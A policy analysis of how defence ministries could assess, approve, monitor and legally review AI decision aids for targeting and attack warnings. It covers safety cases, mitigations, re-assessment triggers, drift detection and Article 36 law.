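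One answer is to limit what governments do with AI-assisted warnings, as Benjamin Zala proposes. This would keep the software on tasks where errors are recoverable and testers can gather a long record. But officials can't easily forget an alert they have seen. Even if a ministry allows an alert only to prompt a search for more evidence, a head of government who sees "attack probable" may think of little else. Exercises can test the restriction by comparing the decisions of officials who see the alert with those of officials who see only the evidence it prompted analysts to find.

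A ministry could also run the system in parallel on live data without acting on its outputs. This would reveal delays, broken feeds and false alarms that would not appear in laboratory tests. Someone outside the warning staff should keep the outputs sealed until the analysts have recorded their own judgements, so that the two are independent. The ministry also has to decide beforehand what to do if the system reports an attack during a real crisis. Unsealing the outputs would end the trial and give the leader an unproven warning when an error would be most dangerous, but keeping them sealed might mean ignoring a correct warning.

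Parallel running provides statistical evidence slowly. A system that makes an estimate every hour produces 8,760 a year, but estimates from one quiet month are nearly identical, so it is more sensible to count false alarms per year. By the same rule of three, three years without a false alarm are compatible with an average of one a year, and it would take 300 years without one to show that the average was below one a century. Each substantial update to the model would restart the count. If no attack comes during the trial, the trial also provides no evidence that the system would detect one.

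The remaining answer is to refuse the system. This forgoes some benefits, since software might notice a preparation that tired analysts overlook. It is still the right answer for a system that recommends the use of force, because an error could lead directly to war and no feasible test could show that such errors are rare enough. The case for refusing the warning component is weaker if it is used on its own. A ministry could run it in parallel for several years, including at least one large foreign exercise, and then use it only to direct analysts to evidence they can check. If exercises showed that leaders treated those prompts as warnings of an attack, the ministry should stop using it altogether.

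## Approval, mitigations and triggers for a new assessment

An assessment ends with a recommendation to refuse a system, approve it, or approve it only for some uses. For a targeting aid that did well in the desert but had few trials in cities, the team might write: "Approve for identifying military vehicles in open desert, in daylight, with at least five qualified analysts on duty, until 30 June." Any other use would need a new assessment. Without an end date, the approval would last until someone withdrew it, and people may lack the time or courage to do so.

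The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for all the ministry's AI projects, forbids the use of AI where the problems of assuring its behaviour create too much risk, and requires staff to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. However, the ministry's introduction to the directive states that almost any concept is "much more likely" to be deliverable safely than to be inherently unacceptable. An organisation that starts from this expectation will probably ask its assessors for conditions for approval more often than it accepts a refusal.

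### Residual risk and the person who accepts it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. The record should list each remaining hazard, its rating, and the evidence and mitigations that rating depends on. It should also include the name of the person who accepted the risk and when that acceptance ends.

In the British system, residual risk determines who must approve a project. A Critical risk goes to the ministry's second most senior civil servant, or exceptionally to a minister, while a Moderate or Minor one stays with the service or organisation concerned. But the directive defines residual risk as the risk when mitigations are "in place and working as intended". A project team that assumes its users will check every output carefully therefore gets a lower rating, and a less senior person can approve the project. It would be safer to leave each mitigation out of the rating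 until someone has measured its effect.

Whoever accepts the risk needs the power to stop the system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024) places ownership and acceptance of risk in the chain of command. People there have that power but may also badly want the system, so any written dissent by the assessors should stay attached to the record. When AI passes from developers to operational users, the AI directive requires the responsible officer on the receiving side to understand and accept the risk. A new commander should do the same, because a predecessor's signature does not show that the new commander has read the file.

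### A safety case that others can attack

A safety case breaks the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the targeting aid, the main claim might be that a unit using it within its approved limits strikes fewer civilian vehicles than the same unit would without it. The figures below are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible challenge |
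|---|---|---|
| The model mislabels at most 1 percent of civilian lorries | No errors in 300 trials | Many of the pictures show the same convoy |
| Analysts catch four-fifths of its mistakes | An 18-day trial with 60 planted errors | The analysts knew about the trial |
| Enough analysts are on duty | Three months of rosters | Some of those listed were on loan to another unit |
| The unit makes more mistakes without the aid | A trial of the same unit working by hand | The two trials used different kinds of target |

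If a critic shows that the 300 pictures came from one convoy, the first claim loses its support, and the main claim fails unless the team finds better evidence. A long report that doesn't show which conclusion depends on which test is much harder to challenge in this way.

Safety cases are prone to bias because the people who write them usually want the system approved. They may collect evidence for a decision already made, as happened with the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft. A ministry can reduce this danger by paying a second team to find the weakest claim before anyone signs.

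### Mitigations, strongest first

AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and document risk mitigation measures*, a guide for defence acquisition staff, explains that the US system safety standard lists mitigations in order of decreasing effectiveness, starting with eliminating the hazard. Procedures and training come last. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence* notes that they are vulnerable to human error and staff turnover, and that a written warning may not be the only control for a hazard in the two worst severity categories without a specific waiver. This is a problem for decision aids because the safeguard armed forces mention most often, a person who checks the output, is a procedure and therefore belongs to the least effective category.

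Developers can prevent some errors by **removing the function** that could cause them. For example, no trial is needed to show that warning software won't propose a wrong strike if it can't propose strikes at all. But users may find a substitute, such as pasting the warning into a general chatbot and asking what to do. Removal is also harder with a language model, because the ability usually remains in the model even when developers block requests for it. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that operators are likely to use an all-purpose assistant for tasks that nobody has tested, and recommend restricting such models to a defined set of tasks.

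One mitigation is to add an interlock to the system's design, which blocks an action until some condition holds. For example, a targeting aid could keep a site off the target list until an analyst attaches an image less than 30 days old. This is a firmer remedy for old records than the flags US Central Command added to Maven after Minab, since a busy user can dismiss a flag. But an interlock only works against a fault that someone foresaw, and people in a hurry may defeat it by attaching an image they haven't examined.

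**Independent checks** work as a mitigation if they use different evidence and the person making them can change the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to sort arrangements between people and software by how much the person's answers can affect the output. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the process or let it continue. In "endpoint action", the software does its work and then the person makes one real choice, such as picking one of several routes. In "involved interaction", the person answers questions along the way, and the answers change what the software does next.

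By this definition, a general who can only approve or reject a proposed target is doing trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues think people in this role may be especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to halt the process. They think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, but it makes responsibility harder to assign because the person and the software both shape the result at many points. The argument is theoretical, so it can't show how many mistakes changing the arrangement would prevent.

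One mitigation is to change the display. The evidence is stronger for displays that help users verify an output, for example by showing the date of an image, than for displays that only explain it. A permanent notice that the software can make mistakes probably has little effect after the first week.

**Training users** is worthwhile because every other mitigation depends on people who understand it. The West Point cadets' resistance to wrong advice is encouraging, but it may have had causes other than their training.

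Nobody seems to have published a trial that compares these five approaches on the same decision aid, so the ranking rests mostly on experience with physical equipment. An invented example suggests why it may also hold for software. Suppose an aid makes 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000, and users accept 20 percent of them when calm and 80 percent when hurried. An interlock that blocks recommendations based on old records stops 25 of the 50 before anyone sees them. Training cuts the acceptance rate to 10 percent when users are calm, but only to 70 percent when they are hurried. In calm conditions, both measures leave 5 wrong decisions. In a rush, the interlock leaves 20 and the training leaves 35. A ministry that tested them only in calm conditions would find them equally effective and might buy the cheaper one.

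### Written roles and contracts

Assaad and Williams recommend a written account of roles. This should also state what the system does not do. For a targeting aid, it might read: "The software ranks sites by military value. It does not check whether a building is still in military use. The analyst on duty checks this against a recent image, spends at least ten minutes on each site, and may suspend any target."

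An assessor can test such a statement with arithmetic. Checking 340 targets a day at ten minutes each takes about 57 hours of work, so the unit needs five analysts on twelve-hour shifts. If it has only two, they can't do the check the document describes. Chiodo and colleagues mention the term "moral crumple zone" for a person left in that position, who takes the blame for an accident while the faulty system stays in use.

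Assessors depend on the procurement contract for the evidence they examine. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out that the contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for which failures. They want states to publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, and to keep the ability to test suppliers' claims independently. They also say that "AI as a service" is difficult to assess because the supplier keeps updating the model, usually through a cloud platform. The ministry then has no finished product to certify, and the version it tested may be replaced within months. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of every change and let the military keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

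The British directive requires documented origins for all training and test data, and advises contract teams to seek access to the data and algorithms as well as the finished model. Applied strictly, the requirement for documented origins would exclude most commercial language models, because their developers disclose little about their training data. A ministry that still wants to use one should record the missing information as a residual risk instead of accepting the supplier's general assurances as documentation.

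US policy has moved away from supplier restrictions. In a January 2026 memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Under contracts that follow this order, a developer's ban on using its model to choose targets can't serve as a mitigation, so the military has to set and enforce any such limit itself.

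### CSET's recommendations on operators and units

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, made five recommendations to commanders in April 2025. They appear in CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, and all of them concern people and organisations instead of the technology:

- **Deployment criteria.** Commanders should set the time, place and context in which a unit may use an aid, and be able to reverse the decision. CSET's model is the US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a gun that can fire automatically but that crews may switch to this setting only under strict conditions.
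- **Operator qualification.** Training should combine classroom teaching with practice. People who use an aid in lethal operations should pass an examination suited to their role.
- **Continuous certification of units.** Leaders should regularly certify that the whole unit can carry out a commander's intent with the aid, and share performance data with data scientists and test specialists.
- **Responsible AI officers.** Each unit should have someone who teaches colleagues about AI, passes on new information and reports incidents, much as safety officers do now.
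- **Incident records.** These officers should document the system's flaws and users' mistakes.

Certifying units as well as individuals is the most useful of these ideas, because five qualified analysts can still form an unsafe unit if they all work from one database or if two of them are always away. But CSET gives no pass marks or intervals between certifications, so a ministry would have to set both. The officers work in the unit every day, so they are well placed to notice that colleagues have stopped opening the images, but they will find it hard to tell the commander to stop using the aid. They should be able to report directly to the assessment team. Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers have a similar title but a different job. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* describes one for each major defence organisation, not one for each unit.

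### Triggers with numbers and owners

The British directive calls for a new risk assessment when "material changes" to a project's scope or outputs suggest that its overall risk has changed. Without a numerical threshold, people can argue for months about whether a change is material. The table gives each trigger a measurable threshold and an owner who must report when the system crosses it. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real team would derive them from its own hazard log and trials.

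| Trigger | Illustrative threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Answers change in more than 20 of 1,000 stored test cases | Ministry's test team |
| New data source | Any new feed, or an extra delay of ten minutes in an existing one | Data manager |
| New region or mission | First use outside the area or target types in the approval | Operations officer |
| Age of target data | More than 5 percent of listed sites have no image from the past 30 days | Intelligence database manager |
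| Decision tempo | Median review time below ten minutes per site for three days | Responsible AI officer |
| Staffing | Fewer than five qualified analysts on duty | Personnel officer |
| Override rate | Rejections leave the range of 2 to 8 percent over 500 recommendations, or analysts miss more than 30 percent of planted errors | Responsible AI officer |
| Incident or near miss | One strike on a wrong target, or one wrong target that someone stops after approval | Safety officer |

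The owner should have access to the figure but no stake in it. For example, a commander who wants more targets should not be the person responsible for reporting that the unit is approving them too fast.

Crossing a threshold need not always start a full assessment, because users would soon stop reporting changes if every small one required a month of work. A new data feed might need two days of tests on the parts it affects, while a wrong strike should suspend that use of the decision aid at once.

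Use in a new region triggers a new assessment because machine learning models often work less well in conditions that differ from their training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If its developers trained it on images of Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. Conditions can also change where a system is already in use. Models that predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020 because the pandemic had changed people's habits.

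The staffing trigger conflicts with one of the reasons for buying these systems, which is to reduce staff. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. A force that expects similar reductions will be tempted to treat the minimum number of analysts as waste, so the approval should state what each analyst is there to check.

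The override rate, the share of recommendations that users reject, is easy to measure but easily misread, because it can stay the same while more errors get through. Suppose an aid is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and users reject four-fifths of its mistakes and none of its correct recommendations. The override rate is 4 percent, and 10 wrong recommendations in 1,000 get through. If the aid's error rate rises to 20 percent and hurried users reject only a fifth of its mistakes, the override rate is still 4 percent, but 160 wrong recommendations in 1,000 get through. The table includes planted errors because they would expose this change.

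### Detecting slow change

Drift is a gradual change that makes a system less reliable than it was at approval. The British directive requires monitoring of the operating environment and the AI's performance, at a frequency that suits the use. It also recommends, but does not require, that an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions.

One method compares new inputs with those from the original tests, for example by counting how many images come from cities or were taken in poor light. This gives early warning but misses some changes. If the enemy starts moving missiles in ordinary lorries, the images look the same as before, but "civilian lorry" is no longer always the right answer. To detect such a change, analysts have to check a random sample of outputs, including ones nobody questioned, against other evidence.

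Triggers that depend on a distinct event can miss slow change. Suppose a decision aid's error rate starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.3 percentage points a month, reaching 5.6 percent after a year. Even with perfect measurement, a trigger that requires a one-point rise over the previous month would never activate. A trigger that requires a one-point rise over the rate at approval would activate in the fourth month.

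Real measurements are noisier. If analysts re-check 200 outputs a month, they should find about four errors at first and about eight in the sixth month. But they would find eight or more in about one month in 20 even if nothing had changed. A running total makes a real increase easier to distinguish from chance. Over six months, the analysts would find about 37 errors instead of the expected 24, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 times.

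These samples miss some changes because everyone relies on the same wrong record. At Minab, a random check against the old database would have made the error look correct. A ministry therefore also needs a limit on the age of images and a fixed end date for the approval, since neither depends on anybody noticing a change.

Users can also change over time. Karina Vold of the University of Toronto, in Erskine's collection, recommends continual monitoring because a tool can become part of how its user thinks, so changing or losing it affects the user's own abilities. A unit could have its analysts work one shift a month without the aid, to measure their unaided skill and help preserve it.

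### Reviews after mistakes

In the same collection, Ashley Deeks asks the Australian defence department to commit to deliberate and transparent after-action reviews of AI errors in the field, with reviews of civilian casualties as a possible model. Reviewers need the system's logs to establish which version of the model was running, what the screen showed and how long anyone looked at it. They should then check whether the team had listed the hazard in the hazard log. If it had, either the mitigation failed or the rating was wrong. Otherwise, the team should look for other hazards it missed for the same reason.

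Reviewing only known errors gives a distorted picture, because a strike on the wrong building may never be discovered. A unit should also review a random sample of strikes, as well as near misses, which are more common than disasters and less painful to discuss. Reviews should be quick, because other units may repeat a mistake while a long inquiry, like the one into Minab, continues. Reviewers can issue a safety warning within days and leave the question of blame to a slower inquiry.

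### When war overrides the triggers

One objection to these triggers is that nobody will follow them in a war. A war can cross most of the thresholds in its first week, as the force moves to a new region, the tempo rises, analysts fall ill and images go out of date. The rules would require a new assessment just when the force has the least time for one.

The objection is more than hypothetical under current US policy. The January memo calls for vendors' newest models to be in use within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memo also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to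 Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth called this a "wartime approach" and said the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as operational risks.

Hegseth is right that delay can be dangerous. A unit that switches off its aid mid-battle has to work by hand, perhaps with people who are out of practice, and it could make more mistakes. This is a reason to plan the response in advance. The team can test the aid at wartime speed before a war, so that the approval covers 340 targets a day. It can also set a fallback for each trigger. If review times drop too low, for instance, the unit could keep using the aid for vehicles in open country but require a second source for any building.

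Some commanders will still need to override a trigger, and if the rules don't allow it, they will hide it. A waiver should name the person who grants it, state the reason, and lapse after seven days unless someone more senior renews it. This takes a few minutes and leaves a record for the later review. It won't restrain leaders who see the whole process as an obstacle, because they can also waive the rule on waivers. But the Pentagon's board has no power over statutory requirements, so Congress could protect a few of the most important triggers from it by writing them into law.

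## Legal review of decision aids

Before fielding a new weapon, most states have a treaty duty to check whether they can use it lawfully, and the check can lead them to reject it. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers software that only gives advice.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to review any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state can't use it if the prohibition covers all circumstances, and reviewers set limits if it covers only some. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed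 in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground. Reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist of suitable conditions.

The treaty doesn't specify who does the review. A committee, a single official or even a commander in the field may do it, though Buchan doubts that commanders could get the technical help they would need to review AI. Reviewers consider the normal or expected use of the system, not every possible misuse. A state that buys a system must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's opinion or another state's review.

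More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel, whose targeting software has attracted the most attention, have not joined. According to Buchan, the US reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 binds states outside the treaty. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that legal review was the best way to ensure that it used only lawful means of warfare, but it did not accept a duty to conduct reviews. Buchan counts Israel among the states that conduct them, but an article in the legal journal JUSTICE says Israel has not adopted review procedures.

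### Whether a decision aid counts

The Protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method". Lawyers generally use "weapon" for something that can carry out an attack, which excludes software that only produces a list. A "method" is a general way of using weapons, such as bombing from high altitude. The dispute is mainly about "means". Buchan uses a common definition of the term as equipment that isn't a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force.

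Buchan concludes that Lavender is a means of warfare under that definition because it helps people find targets, even though a person makes the final decision. The same applies to Gospel, which Israel uses to identify buildings as targets, and Where's Daddy?, which reportedly alerts operators when a target is at home. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not count.

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) report in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the ICRC treats aids built into weapon platforms as means of warfare, and aids that influence how forces use weapons as methods of warfare. A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) goes further, proposing reviews of "technologies of warfare" in general, because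 other equipment may affect what a force can do as much as weapons do.

One argument against reviewing decision aids is that earlier commentators often treated "means" as another word for weapons. Another is that an aid's impact is arguably indirect, because a person stands between its output and any attack. The wider definition of "means" is also hard to limit, because weather forecasts, radios and spreadsheets all help a force attack, and states that don't yet review their missiles are unlikely to review such tools. The US reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", so Maven could escape review unless lawyers considered it an integral part of a weapon system. According to the CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, Canada takes a middle position on a related question, holding that the duty applies to some cyber capabilities but not all.

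I find the argument for review stronger when an aid proposes particular targets. A radar that guides a missile needs review as part of the missile system, and a target list can do more than a radar to determine who dies. It would be odd to exempt the list just because it reaches the missile crew through an officer. A workable limit is to require review when the output names, ranks or helps verify something the armed forces may attack. A ministry would then have to review a general-purpose language model once it planned to use the model for targeting, but not if staff used it only to draft letters.

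Warning software fits the categories least well. If it only estimates whether a neighbour is about to attack, it arguably adds little to a state's offensive capability, and the state may consult it before any war begins. Article 36 may therefore apply least clearly to the system that could do the most damage. This matters for the ANU proposal because a government can't assume its lawyers will already have examined such a system.

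### What states do in practice

States publish little about their legal reviews, and most of what they publish concerns weapons. Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) conclude that neither states nor experts have systematically addressed the review of decision aids. Some states may review decision aids in secret, but outsiders can't tell how many do or how strictly.

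Published rules on modified equipment show how states might handle AI that changes often. The UK government (2016, quoted by Buchan) says it reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. The Australian Department of Defence requires a review before new or "materially modified" weapons, means and methods enter service. Its newer guide sets out plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives, including while they are in use. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, the lawyer Damian Copeland also includes a stage for monitoring whether an autonomous weapon remains lawful in use.

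Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. Giving software that defends a state's own networks the ability to attack an enemy's is a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel is not. Retraining a targeting aid is harder to classify because its function stays the same, but it may start to make different mistakes. The stored test cases that a safety team uses to decide when to re-assess a system could help lawyers see how much the aid's answers have changed.

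### What the law asks of the person who decides

A legal review can't establish in advance that every attack will be lawful, because that depends on the circumstances of each attack. Commanders and planners have to apply three rules, and each rule requires them to know certain facts about the decision aid.

| Rule | What people must do | What they need to know about the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives | What evidence supports the label, how old it is, and how often such labels are wrong in similar places |
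| Proportionality | Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | How the aid estimates who is present, and which kinds of harm it leaves out |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the facts change | Which checks the aid does not make, which options it did not show, and whether it reports changes after approval |

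The Protocol also requires people who are in doubt to presume that a school or a house is not in military use. This protects civilians only if someone has a doubt, and a planner may have none if an aid shows "military facility" without the date of the record. By Bloomberg's account, something like this may have happened at Minab.

An aid can estimate how many civilians are in a building, but the law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so a commander has to judge whether the harm would be excessive. Even an accurate estimate can mislead if conditions change before the attack. Suppose an aid counts phones in a block of flats at two in the afternoon and estimates that four people are inside, but the attack takes place at two in the morning, when forty may be asleep there. The commander needs to know when the count was taken as well as the number.

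Buchan applies this to the Where's Daddy? system. Attacking people at home puts their families and neighbours at risk, so reviewers should warn commanders of that risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike. They should also tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive munition.

Whether a check is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, and an army under fire can't check as much as one that prepares a target list weeks ahead. But a ministry that dismissed most of the staff who did the checks would have a weak case for calling them infeasible.

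### How far a person may rely on the output

The law allows people to use software when they make these judgements. In *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024), Zhou (ICRC) and Greipl (Geneva Academy) say that an output may inform a legal judgement but must not replace it. They want users to have enough time to question outputs and a separate source of data to check them against. They would limit some aids to defined tasks or places, and urge particular caution with aids that recommend actions or predict how dangerous someone is. They would keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and might restrict systems that keep learning while in use.

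Zhou and Greipl also want states to consider a legal review of every aid that helps them decide on force during a war, even if only as policy. A policy avoids the dispute over whether these aids are "means of warfare", because a ministry can adopt it without accepting that Article 36 requires the review. However, a later minister can drop the policy without breaking the treaty.

Blanchard and Bruun explain why rules for autonomous weapons don't fully apply to decision aids. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before activating it, so the main worry is whether that assessment will still be valid when the weapon strikes. Users of a decision aid make the assessment while consulting its output, which could distort their judgment. Safeguards for aids therefore have to ensure that users can challenge, correct or ignore the output. Aids also affect more of the targeting process,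 including the choice of targets long before an attack.

The distinction between a decision aid and an autonomous weapon can disappear in use, as it does when a Patriot crew switches to automatic fire. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an aid effectively becomes an autonomous weapon if its users passively approve what it recommends. Legal reviewers have to judge a system by its expected use. If trials show that hurried users approve nearly everything, then passive approval is the expected use, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

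SIPRI's comparison leaves open whether diplomats should discuss decision aids together with autonomous weapons, separately, or only as part of military AI in general. Dorsey, Bo and two colleagues want more attention to decision aids specifically. In a submission to the UN, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems*, they urge states to reassert human legal and cognitive reasoning in military decisions, recognise how aids subtly influence judgement, and strengthen international discussion of the aids. Bo says that calling the systems "mere tools" obscures how deeply they influence decisions.

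The Israeli experiments, in which personnel trusted an aid less than they trusted human officers, are some evidence against the fear that users obey aids without question. They don't rebut Bo's point, because an aid can influence a decision by determining which targets anyone considers. The larger weakness of the three steps is that a ministry could claim to have taken them without changing anything. "Reassert human reasoning" becomes testable only when someone turns it into a procedure. For example, a ministry could require officers to write down their reasons for a strike before they see the aid's score, and assessors could then check how often the score changed their minds.

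### When a state is responsible for an AI error

If a false warning leads a state to attack a neighbour, the law on resort to force determines whether that state is responsible. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state that uses force in response to an attack that never happened has broken the law, however careful it was.

Ashley Deeks tentatively prefers a more lenient test, which excuses an honest and objectively reasonable mistake. Little state practice supports either reading. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US suggested that a mistake of fact might not make a state responsible, and Britain, France, Germany and several other states seemed to agree.

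In one of Deeks's scenarios, a state's armed underwater drones malfunction, mistake two lawfully passing foreign warships for an imminent attack, and sink them. The state had tested the drones, including under realistic conditions. Deeks concludes that the state might not have broken the law on resort to force if its precautions were reasonable, and that the same would presumably apply if it had used a decision aid. But the state should have to prove that its mistake was reasonable, and it might owe compensation even if it does.

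Deeks considers reasonable precautions to include good training data, thorough testing and a legal review. Because errors in this setting are so serious, Deeks would also require very high confidence in the system, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against another AI system. If states think this is more than reasonableness requires, Deeks suggests they adopt a higher standard of "abundance of caution". If an adversary had poisoned a state's data, the state would probably still be responsible, provided that reasonable security and testing would have exposed the tampering.

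Other lawyers put less weight on what the state believed. The International Law Blog (2026) argues that AI strengthens a trend towards judging states by the effects of their actions, because the systems' opacity makes it hard to establish what a state intended or knew. Buchan examines the same issue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026). If only effects count, a state cannot use its assessment file to excuse a mistaken attack.

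Under Deeks's test, the file could be important evidence, because lawyers judge reasonableness by what a state knew when it acted, and a dated record shows this better than an explanation written afterwards. Suppose a government struck its neighbour after a false warning. It would have the strongest case if the file showed successful tests on past military exercises and the log showed that analysts had found a second, independent source. If assessors had approved the software only for raising the alert level, the government would struggle to justify a strike based on the same output as reasonable. A recorded warning that the software confused exercises with attacks, followed by a waiver, would weaken its case even more.

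Officials might respond by keeping such warnings out of the file. That would be a poor legal strategy if the state carries the burden of proof, because the state would have little evidence that it had taken care. Secrecy is a more serious problem, because the neighbour will decide within hours whether to retaliate and has no reason to trust a classified file it can't read. A government that hopes to use its assessment in this way should prepare a version it could release quickly, with enough technical detail for the other side to check.

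### Legal review and safety assessment compared

A legal review and a safety assessment can use the same test results to answer different questions.

| | Legal review | Safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the state lawfully use the system in the way it expects to? | Is the risk of any serious harm low enough for this use? |
| Timing | From early study until entry into service, and after a material change | Before use, and whenever a re-assessment trigger requires it |
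| Evidence | Legal rules, the planned use, technical reports and test results | The hazard log, trials of the model and its users, and records from operations |
| Outcome | Prohibition, approval, or approval with legal limits | Refusal, approval, or approval with limits, with a named person accepting the residual risk |

Deeks notes that the law does not specify how confident a state must be that a new weapon will comply with it. Buchan says that good test results without a technical explanation may reflect luck, and thinks reviewers should restrict or refuse an AI system if experts can't show that it is explainable, predictable and secure. A reviewer who applied this standard strictly would come close to doing a safety assessment, but Buchan also says that Article 36 itself does not require a technical review of how well the system works.

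An aid that identifies enemy tanks in an uninhabited desert could pass a legal review and fail a safety assessment. Suppose it almost never mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, but 2 percent of the targets it recommends are friendly tanks. In a battle with 500 recommendations, it would recommend attacking ten friendly tanks, and careful users who accepted a fifth of its mistakes would attack two. Targeting law protects civilians and people who can no longer fight, but it doesn't protect soldiers from their own side's mistakes. A lawyer could therefore approve the aid, but a safety team should refuse it until someone reduces the error, just as one should have objected to Patriot's poor record of identifying friendly aircraft.

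There are good reasons to combine much of the legal review with the risk assessment. Both need people who understand the model, access to the supplier's data and realistic trials, all of which are scarce. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) combines technical and legal analysis of these systems. A lawyer who watches the operator trials would also learn more about expected use than one who reads a summary.

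The legal review and the risk assessment should still end in separate decisions. Goussac and Liivoja (2025), in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, say that a finding that the expected use is unlawful should overrule any advice in favour of using the system, whereas a finding that it is lawful leaves room for technical, ethical and other advice. If the two decisions were merged, a ministry could treat illegality as one more risk for a senior official to accept, or present a lawyer's approval as proof that the system is safe. The ministry would do better to run one set of tests, share the results and re-assessment triggers, and require two signed conclusions, either of which can stop the system.

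## Assessment within defence ministries and armed forces

Most of the assessment that Assaad and Williams propose would have to take place inside defence ministries, because they own the systems, hold the classified information and employ the users. The United States, Britain, Australia and NATO all have rules that cover part of it. The British rules come closest to covering it for targeting aids because they apply to all military AI, whereas the most senior American review is for weapons that choose their own targets. None of these rules clearly covers software that advises a head of government on going to war.

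### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapon systems, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase still has no clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons need approval twice, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold's *The NDAA* (2026). The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. The same group, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research, must approve it again before it enters service.

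The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. Under a law passed in December 2025, the Pentagon must notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons. The directive also requires the senior officials to review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

Most decision aids fall outside this process. The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, which strike only targets that a person has selected and can include functions that find and rank possible targets, but these weapons normally need no senior review. Software like Maven, which sends recommendations to people, is not by itself a weapon system. So although a drone that picks its own target needs senior approval twice, software that proposes hundreds of targets a day needs none under this directive, even if its users accept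 nearly all of them.

### The 2024 national security framework

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that covered many more decision aids. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also had to keep a person involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and "informing" could cover warning software. For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, have it reviewed by people who had not developed it, train its operators and monitor it in service.

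The 2024 framework was close to what Assaad and Williams propose, but it was presidential policy, which a later president can replace without Congress. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025. Basumallik and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Even if the 2024 framework is still formally in force, it would give little support to an official who wanted to refuse a system while the newer policy is to adopt models faster.

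### Section 1533

Congress sets much of US defence policy through an annual law, the National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1533 of the 2026 act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires the Pentagon to create a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models across the department.

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
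| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on AI in particular fields |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing every "major" AI system |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team and pass its duties to a successor |

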